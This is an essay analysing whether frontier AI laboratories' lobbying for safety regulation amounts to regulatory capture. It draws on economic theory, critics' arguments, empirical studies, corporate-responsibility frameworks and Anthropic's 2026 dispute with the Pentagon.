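The Chicago economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas the usual explanation is that governments adopt it to protect the public. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought that established firms would usually prefer protection from newcomers to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

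Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it, and a retrospective in ProMarket calls his most famous line an overclaim. His colleague Sam Peltzman later defended a less absolute version of the argument, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. For example, American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's, since a testing law could make people safer and also protect the laboratories that asked for it.

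In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how such laws win support. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, hoping to talk officials out of wasteful ones. To his surprise, some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He compared the politics of regulation to the politics of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can state in public. Bootleggers support the laws because they gain customers when bars are closed.

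When the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers is applied to AI, people who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and the laboratories are the bootleggers. But the bootleggers did not believe that drink was sinful, whereas many people at the laboratories do seem to believe that AI is dangerous. A person can believe this and also own a large block of the company's shares. The story also doesn't settle whether bars should close on Sundays, which depends on what drinking does to people, regardless of who profits from the law.

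### How a costly rule can be profitable

A company that asks for a rule will usually have to obey it too, so critics need to explain how it could gain. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the standard explanation. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if they stay in the market, whereas a firm that cuts prices to ruin them loses money while the price war lasts. For instance, a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

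A company gains from a rule if the rule raises the price the company can charge by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose a hypothetical company has $20 billion in annual sales and a rule costs it $20 million a year, or 0.1% of sales. If the rule drives out a competitor and the company can then charge 1% more without losing customers, it takes in an extra $200 million a year and ends up $180 million better off.

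That result depends on the customers staying. The more easily they can switch, the less the price can rise, and if they have a perfect substitute it won't rise at all. Cheap models that anyone can download are an obvious substitute for the leading laboratories' products. An audit requirement would therefore be worth much more to those laboratories if the law also restricted downloadable models.

The kind of cost matters as well. A tax on every sale gives each firm a reason to charge more, but a fixed yearly bill stays the same however much the firm sells, so a rival that survives the bill will compete much as before. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs protect large firms mainly by driving small ones out or discouraging new ones from starting. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis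 of Special Interest Regulation*, recognise in their model that a potential newcomer has to consider its whole average cost before entering.

There is some evidence that regulation favors large firms over small ones across the economy. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) estimated the compliance costs of all significant American regulations from 1970 to 2018. After compliance costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. These results are averages over many kinds of rules, so they are a reason to check an AI law for this effect, but they don't show that any particular law has it.

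### A $20 million bill, with and without a threshold

In another invented case, a law requires each AI developer to maintain a safety framework, file reports and pay for an audit, which together cost $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. One version of the law applies to every developer, and the other applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same revenue threshold that California's SB 53 sets for its heavier duties.

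| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share of revenue if the law starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $200 million | 10% | 0% |

Without a threshold, the $200 million company pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the $20 billion company. If the smaller company has a 10% profit margin, complying with the law costs it all of its profit. The threshold removes that burden, and with it the main way a fixed cost keeps newcomers out.

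The threshold hurts companies just above it. At the same profit rate, a company approaching $500 million in revenue earns nearly $50 million a year. When it crosses the threshold it owes $20 million, and it needs $700 million in revenue to bring its profit back to $50 million. Some companies might prefer to stay small or sell themselves to a larger one. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties over several years, or by requiring a cheaper audit from companies that have only just crossed the threshold.

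Other costs do not depend on the threshold. Large customers may insist on audited suppliers, so an exempt start-up could still have to pay for an audit. If a law requires government approval before release, the delay may cost a developer more than the paperwork does. A company with plenty of revenue from older models can survive a three-month wait that would bankrupt a company with one product.

The exemption is also weak evidence of the laboratories' good intentions, because laws tend to favor small firms whoever asks for them. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence over political decisions than their market share would give them. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%.

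### Critics who fear entrenched incumbents

David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. In 2025, he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in the Washington Examiner. He repeated the charge in August 2026 on the podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). After Amodei called in September for a slowdown, Sacks told the laboratories to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

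Other free-market writers make related arguments. Reason (2025) argues that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other well-funded incumbents, which can meet requirements that shut others out. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the word "capture" is too kind, since big business originated the regulations.

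The columnist Erick Erickson makes this objection in more detail in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He argues that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily but a start-up cannot. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would fall heavily on a company whose models are used everywhere. Erickson finds it telling that Amodei asks for audits in his September essay but does not mention product liability.

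The contrast is a good one, but his conclusion is less secure. Liability may also be hard on a start-up, which one lawsuit could bankrupt. The Washington Examiner piece that quotes Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to burden new competitors by endorsing legislation that adds liability costs. If supporting liability and omitting it both count as evidence of capture, then neither is good evidence of the company's motives. A critic would need to say in advance which kind of liability rule would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, and then check whether Anthropic opposed it.

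Erickson also notes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, have funded groups that campaign for AI safety, and expects an AI agency to draw its experts from organisations with the same donors. These ties are a reason to seek advice from people outside that network. They don't show that the donors' fears are a pretext, because people who feared AI might well have invested in the company that seemed to share their fears.

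Sacks's cartel charge has a basis in theory. Salop and colleagues show that firms can profit from a rule that raises only their own costs, because it has the same effect as an agreement among them to produce less. A joint slowdown could similarly help the leading laboratories, which spend enormous sums trying to overtake each other. Erickson puts OpenAI's expected loss for the year at about $14 billion. But if a cartel restrains only its members, outsiders can take their customers. By Erickson's own estimate, Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a pause that covered only the leaders would let Meta catch up. The cartel charge therefore applies mostly to a pause that also covered Meta, because that would preserve the leaders' advantage.

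Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer that competes with the leading laboratories and so has its own interest in the dispute. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports his objection that "market-dominant" laboratories would get to "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body that they expect to launch by early 2027. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would not answer Gomez's objection, because a standard could specify tests that suit the way the companies that wrote it already build models. Smaller companies would then face higher costs as soon as they grew large enough for the law to cover them. It would be safer for a public agency to write the standards, or at least for companies like Cohere and independent researchers to have enough votes to block a bad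 one.

### Critics who fear weak rules

Critics of corporate power also distrust the laboratories, but they want more regulation. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, the journalist Timothy Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. According to Karpf, Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the agency could already do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

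Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but doubts that his sincerity will survive commercial pressure. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would oblige other companies to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already paid for. Sacks could agree that the proposals benefit Anthropic, but he would respond by regulating less, while Karpf wants the government to write stricter rules without letting the industry shape them.

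A company may have good reasons to propose its own practices as law. It knows they are feasible, and its rivals cannot dismiss them as impossible. But legislators may mistake what one company does for the most that any company could do. A law that required only the 14-day wait that Anthropic already observes between models would place no new burden on the company. Amodei has asked for a much longer wait, which is some evidence against Karpf's generalisation.

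Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to admit. Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's, and has named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as a suitable group. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

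Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because of the threat of severe fines. A laboratory that invites evaluators can change the terms or ask them to leave. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Sacks, who disagrees with Karpf about nearly everything else, also says METR is not independent, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

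Karpf also raises the question of pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects the evaluators to apply for jobs at the company sooner or later. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. As a precedent, he cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

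Pay is probably the easier problem to fix. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales. The government could collect that money from every large laboratory, hire the evaluators itself, and forbid them to take a job at a company for a year or two after inspecting it. METR's small size is harder to fix quickly, because few people have the skills and most of them already work for the laboratories.

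Outside evaluators need a law to give them authority. Amodei and Karpf are closer on this point than they sound, since Amodei also wants Congress to require outside auditing. They disagree about whether evaluators are useful before Congress acts. A voluntary trial could be useful to legislators by showing what access evaluators need and which information the laboratory is reluctant to share. It would do harm if legislators treated it as a substitute for a law. Outsiders can judge a trial by its terms, in particular whether the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's permission and what happens to their access after they publish something damaging.

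### What researchers have found

Regulatory capture seems especially likely in AI, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. This gap in knowledge is also one of the main reasons to think laboratories should advocate. When policymakers depend on a laboratory for facts, it can steer them while informing them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption.

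*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best early study of how companies exert this influence. Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of the interviewees were American. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

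| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research or controlling access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or sharing only favourable ones | 9 |
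| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |

These figures show how many interviews identified a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. Still, they suggest that interviewees worried less about campaign money than about control over the discussion. Some feared that voluntary commitments and company safety policies were setting the agenda for regulation, a concern close to Karpf's.

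Most of the interviewees who worried about capture expected it to produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those played down the danger. One said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic has now had two profitable quarters in a row. The other said that the argument about barriers to entry did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". That is still a fair point at the frontier, where a $20 million compliance bill adds only 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar run.

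Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though there was hardly any policy to capture in early 2024. They also disagreed about what the public interest was. In 15 of the 17 interviews somebody said that regulation should prevent harm, but interviewees named 14 different goals in all, including innovation, privacy and economic security. Someone who cares most about innovation may therefore see capture in a rule that someone who cares most about safety finds sensible.

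Newer research also finds more signs of companies weakening or evading rules than of companies seeking strict ones. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Disregarding existing laws was the most common mechanism outside public messaging, at 17%, followed by misinterpreting them, at 14%. The arguments that most often accompanied capture were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, and a company that asks for compulsory testing makes neither argument.

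The study has limits, which it partly acknowledges. It took 25 of its articles from a collection about capture and the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three periods that ended in March 2025, more than a year before the laboratories' calls for a slowdown. Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, each article's two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The total also includes lawbreaking, which is a different wrong from rewriting the law, so it overstates how much of the behaviour is capture in the usual sense.

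*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. One would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. The researchers conclude that public comments alone probably do not let companies control the information regulators receive. Their data do not cover private meetings, which Wei's interviewees considered much more important.

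### Amodei's reply and the burden of proof

Amodei answered the free-market critics in August 2026, in a post on X addressed to the investor Gavin Baker. He called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. In his view, releasing models openly helps somewhat but shifts power towards whoever owns the most chips. Fair institutions can spread power instead, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

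He also said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited the revenue threshold in SB 53 and the training-cost threshold in SB 1047, which Anthropic had argued was too low. The testing process Anthropic has proposed to the federal government would be stricter for frontier models than for others, and the company's preferred form of pacing would restrain only the most advanced models.

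This is a good answer to the claim that the existing state laws shut out start-ups, although SB 53 does not exempt small companies quite as completely as Amodei says. A developer below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model still has some lighter duties. The answer is weaker against Gomez and Karpf, who are concerned with who writes the rules and how strict they are, because a law that exempts start-ups could still be too lenient on Anthropic.

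Critics have a burden of proof as well. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Under the standard Carpenter sets out there, a critic must give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, and evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The critic must also show that the industry worked for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it. Tran and colleagues, citing Carpenter, note that showing a rule matches what a group wanted is not enough.

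By this standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not evidence of capture unless someone can show that the law made the public worse off. Critics have a more promising case in the duty to hire outside evaluators, which was removed from the California and New York laws. Industry had opposed the duty, so its removal fits two parts of the definition. A critic would still have to show that the evaluations would have been worth their cost and that industry opposition, rather than legislators' own doubts, led to the removal.

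Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced a rule's benefits but the rule is still better than nothing. Sacks and Erickson need to show strong capture to justify rejecting an AI law outright. Karpf's argument mostly concerns weak capture, for which the natural response is to fix the law.

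### When both motives recommend the same rule

If a testing law would protect the public and also help Anthropic, the company's support for it reveals little about its motives, but the details of the law may reveal more. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much it damages the road, but trucks that ran between stations competed with the railways, which explains the difference.

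Stigler then compared truck weight limits across the states. Limits were stricter where railways faced more competition from trucks, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were better. The laws seem to have served both private interests and the public's interest in its roads. Once there are enough state AI laws, researchers could study them in a similar way, for example by testing whether their thresholds vary with where AI companies are located or with how severe the risks are.

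A good first question about a single proposal is whether it could raise rivals' costs. If it couldn't, Salop and colleagues argue, one can rule out that explanation for a company's support, although this doesn't prove that the rule benefits the public. A requirement that only the three largest laboratories publish their test results would easily pass this test. A ban on releasing downloadable models above a certain capability could raise rivals' costs, so its supporters would need strong independent evidence that such models are dangerous.

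A company's conduct is also informative when its interests conflict with its stated principles. A laboratory that cares about safety should support rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, and take the same position in private meetings as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, so lobbying records and leaked drafts are better evidence than essays. Support from people with nothing to gain also helps, provided they do not depend on the company or its investors for money.

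The clearest evidence may come if the ranking of the companies changes. Amodei wants to restrain the most advanced models but not those that are catching up. That policy restrains Anthropic while it leads, but if it fell behind, the policy would restrain its competitors instead, and Anthropic would give up nothing by supporting it. An outsider should therefore give the most weight to what Anthropic does while it is ahead, especially if a binding limit comes close to passing and the company has to choose between supporting it and keeping its lead.

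## The objection that companies have no mandate to steer policy

If Anthropic accepted a binding limit that made it lose its lead, and if it was right about every risk it had warned of, hardly anyone could accuse it of regulatory capture. Some critics would still object to its lobbying, because nobody elected the company and it can pay for far more political influence than an ordinary citizen.

The laboratories' lobbying can crowd out other people's concerns even when everything the lobbyists say is true. A congressional aide might have ten hours a week for AI and spend eight of them with the laboratories' lobbyists, leaving two for teachers, nurses, small businesses and everyone else. After a year, the aide would know a great deal about what worries the laboratories and very little about what worries anyone else.

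### Friedman and other people's money

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the free-market economist Milton Friedman (1970) gave the best-known argument against executives who pursue social goals. A corporate executive works for the owners, so Friedman argued that the executive should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit for a social goal is spending other people's money: the shareholders' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, or the employees' if wages fall. In effect the executive levies a tax and decides how to spend it, and those are jobs for a government that voters can remove.

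Friedman's reasoning counts more heavily against a laboratory that lobbies for a law that would reduce its profits than against one that lobbies for a law that would raise them. A laboratory that spends $10 million to win a law worth $100 million to it has served its owners, but if it spends the same sum on a law that will cost it $100 million, it has in effect taxed them. This is an odd result, since critics of regulatory capture condemn the profitable lobbying. Friedman did insist on "open and free competition", however, so he would hardly have welcomed a law that shut out start-ups.

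He also anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for the political process. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way without one. This is a good answer to an executive who bypasses the legislature, for instance by agreeing privately with rivals to slow down, but a poor one to an executive who testifies for a bill, because testifying is an attempt to persuade.

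Friedman allowed owners to set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital. He also left executives free to act as private citizens, with their own time and money, so Amodei could pay for a campaign out of his own fortune without breaking the rule. Friedman's argument therefore protects shareholders but does little for political equality, because a billionaire's money buys as much airtime as a company's, and the aide in the example would be no better informed.

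### Should firms be political actors at all?

*Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation* (Palazzo and Scherer, 2006) argues that this division of labour between business and government has broken down. No single state can control global companies, and many of them already do work that governments used to do, such as enforcing labour standards or providing health care. The paper concludes that such companies are political actors and need moral legitimacy, which profit and legal compliance cannot supply. On this view, a company earns moral legitimacy by giving reasons in public and accepting better ones when others offer them. Trying to gain it through lobbying or public relations will not work and may make people angrier.

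*Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, 2011) uses the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as its model. According to the paper, governments failed to agree on forest standards in 1992, and companies and campaign groups founded the Council a year later. The Council's members vote in three chambers, environmental, social and economic, so that no one interest dominates.

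The philosophers Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty argue in *Accountable to Whom?* (2018) that companies should have no say in such a body. They say Palazzo and Scherer treat the firm as a "supervising authority", which holds others to account, when it should be a "functionary" that answers to the people its decisions affect. They would reserve the seats for groups that represent people politically. A company isn't one, because people mostly join it for the work, just as they join a basketball team to play basketball. Anthropic may be a partial exception, since some of its staff joined because of its views on AI, but even a workforce that agrees about AI represents only itself.

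Their main complaint is that competition puts every company under constant pressure to make profits, and therefore to argue for policies that raise them. Even if the aide removed the inequality of power by dividing the ten hours equally between the laboratories and everyone else, Hussain and Moriarty would still expect the laboratories to confuse their own good with the common good.

The strength of this objection depends largely on whether government is really absent. In *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016) define the political role of firms as supplying public goods where public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to do so, but deny that they prefer private rules to law. "Unable" describes the international side of AI well, since there is no world government to set a common limit on the pace of AI development. "Unwilling" is harder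 to apply in a democracy, where an elected official may have considered a rule and rejected it, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. After the veto, a laboratory could still follow the bill's rules itself or ask the legislature to try again, but it had no authority to impose those rules on others, for example through a private standard that smaller developers could not avoid.

### From disclosure to election spending

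The Erb Institute at the University of Michigan worked with business leaders to write the *Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2022), a code for companies that engage in politics. Under the code, a company has a proper basis for speaking on an issue if it helped cause the problem, if the issue affects the company or its commitments, or if the problem threatens the systems society depends on and the company can help. AI laboratories meet all three tests, but the second is so broad that almost any large company could meet it on almost any issue.

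The conditions that follow are stricter. A company's political positions must be its own and not a manager's, and they must match its stated values, including when a trade association lobbies on its behalf. The company must publish its political spending, and it has a responsibility to give elected representatives timely and accurate expertise. The business leaders who support the code promise to begin with one of three steps: a model code for political spending, a reporting standard, or a public ban on using company funds in elections.

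None of these writers had frontier AI laboratories in mind. The table applies their reasoning to the forms of advocacy on the scale, and to disclosure.

| Act | Friedman | Palazzo and Scherer | Hussain and Moriarty | Erb Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose test results | If the law requires it, the owners want it or it pays | Yes | Yes, as an answer to the public | Yes |
| Warn of a danger | If the owners want it or it pays | Yes, if open to rebuttal | Facts, but not policy advice | Yes, based on evidence |
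| Endorse a bill | Same test | Yes, with public reasons | No | Yes, if consistent with its stated values |
| Draft a bill | Same test | Only in an open process | No | Yes, if open about its aims |
| Fund campaigns | Same test | No | No | Disclose it, or give it up |

Palazzo and Scherer care more about where a company makes its case than about what it does. They would accept endorsing a bill in a published letter, which anyone can answer, but not at a private dinner. For Hussain and Moriarty, a laboratory may explain what its evaluators found but should leave the recommendation to others. This is hard in practice, because a legislator who hears that a model can find thousands of software flaws will ask what to do about it, and a witness who refuses to answer isn't very useful.

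The Erb Institute's rule about managers is awkward for Anthropic because Amodei publishes essays under his own name and the company then commits money and staff to many of the same proposals. Readers can't easily tell whether the essays express his own convictions or a position the company reached by some process. The company could help by publishing how it adopts political positions and who inside it can object.

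Funding campaigns has the fewest defenders. A donation to a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, contains no argument that an opponent could rebut. Friedman would allow such donations if they were profitable, but that profit motive worries others. However, the Erb Institute's *Corporate Political Responsibility in a Captured Economy* points out that the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The objection therefore concerns how companies should use their political freedom and cannot lead to a general ban on corporate politics in the United States.

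### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic used its corporate voice against the government. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the administration renamed the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. The company refused on 26 February.

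Besides cancelling the contract, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could not use them for the department's systems either. The legal basis was a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which allows an excluded supplier to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on 9 March, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

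Anthropic also sued in California. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, its lawyers told the Washington court that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company about the label. They also said the government's actions put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in 2026 revenue at risk, though this is Anthropic's own estimate, made as a party to the case.

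The two courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported that she wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". The designation therefore stood, but Lin's order still blocked a wider government ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

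At the appeal hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. Kelly Dunbar, representing the company, answered that a government that did not trust a model could stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported both arguments. One of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday, but the department reaffirmed it on 3 June.

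In August the California court found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes that ruling. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was such a risk.

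Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

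### Refusing a customer and changing the law

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it set conditions only on its own product. The laws on weapons and surveillance stayed the same, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. A statute, by contrast, binds people who never dealt with the company. *When Power Writes the Rules*, a critique that the pseudonymous blogger deepbitcheesebrew wrote with the help of an AI, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has sought legislation too. His June essay includes proposals to prevent the domestic use of autonomous weapons and to close loopholes in surveillance law. Although similar convictions lie behind these proposals and Anthropic's contract terms, the proposals need a majority in Congress rather than just a willing customer.

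A company therefore needs much less of a mandate to refuse a contract than to lobby. Hussain and Moriarty's argument is about who should make policy, and a supplier doesn't make policy by declining a contract. Friedman's objection would be harder to answer, since turning away a large customer costs the owners money. He would want to know that the owners approved, or that the refusal paid for itself, perhaps by attracting staff.

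The government can reasonably reply that voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, and that a supplier able to veto a lawful operation has taken over part of their job. This argument is stronger for AI than for most equipment, because a developer may be able to change how its model behaves after the sale, whereas a manufacturer cannot alter a rifle it has already sold. The argument would also be stronger if every leading laboratory refused the same uses together, because the Pentagon would then have no alternative supplier, and the refusal would have much the same effect as a law without any legislature having approved it.

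But all of this is a reason to buy from another company. It doesn't explain why the government needed a label that could drive away the supplier's other customers. An electoral mandate lets officials decide what the army buys, but it gives them no right to punish a seller for its opinions, which the California court found they had done.

The dispute also weakens one premise of the case for a duty to advocate, that laboratories can help society prepare at modest cost. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars. If officials can respond to disagreement with a designation like this one, a company might reasonably keep quiet when the government most needs to hear an objection. The August ruling offers some protection for speech, but the September ruling leaves officials considerable room to act through purchasing decisions.

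### Can a company's structure supply a mandate?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president, Michael Froman, suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing. Amodei cited years of research into the inner workings of models, done when that research had no commercial value, and a delay of about six months in releasing the first Claude model. These are reasons to think the company means what it says, but they don't give it authority over anyone else.

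Being a public benefit corporation does not give a company that authority either. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public whom the company has harmed or ignored cannot.

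Anthropic's filing to go public on 26 October 2026 describes a more unusual arrangement, which Fortune reported that month. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

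This partly answers Friedman, because people who buy shares after reading the filing know that the company may put its mission ahead of their returns, much as a hospital's backers know that it isn't there to make them rich. It also partly answers Hussain and Moriarty, because trustees without stock have less reason to chase profit, although the company still has to sell enough to pay for its computing power.

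Anthropic's governance structure, if anything, weakens its claim to a mandate. Ordinary shareholders are not the public, but they are numerous and their interests vary. Anthropic has moved power from them to a few trustees and seven founders, none of whom voters can remove. Independence from investors may well make the company's advice more honest, but it does not make the company a representative of anyone.

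OpenAI's structure has a slightly stronger link to the public. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors of the commercial company, which is also a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, negotiated conditions before letting the change go ahead, and they can try to hold the foundation to its charitable mission. But a mission to benefit humanity leaves room for almost any position on an AI bill, and no attorney general approved OpenAI's choice of bills to support.

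Laboratories could gain legitimacy more directly by letting outsiders shape their political positions. A company might publish a draft position, invite unions, researchers and smaller competitors to criticise it, and explain in writing which objections it rejected and why. Palazzo and Scherer would recognise this as a start. It would still not give the company a mandate, since the company would choose whom to invite and make the final decision.

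### If laboratories kept quiet

Defenders of advocacy reply, as Lehane does, that silence shapes policy too. The Erb Institute's *Erb Principles* make a similar argument against Friedman. He assumed that government and society set the rules of the market, but American businesses now dominate campaign finance and lobbying, so they help write those rules. If the companies that want AI rules withdrew from politics, those that oppose rules would remain.

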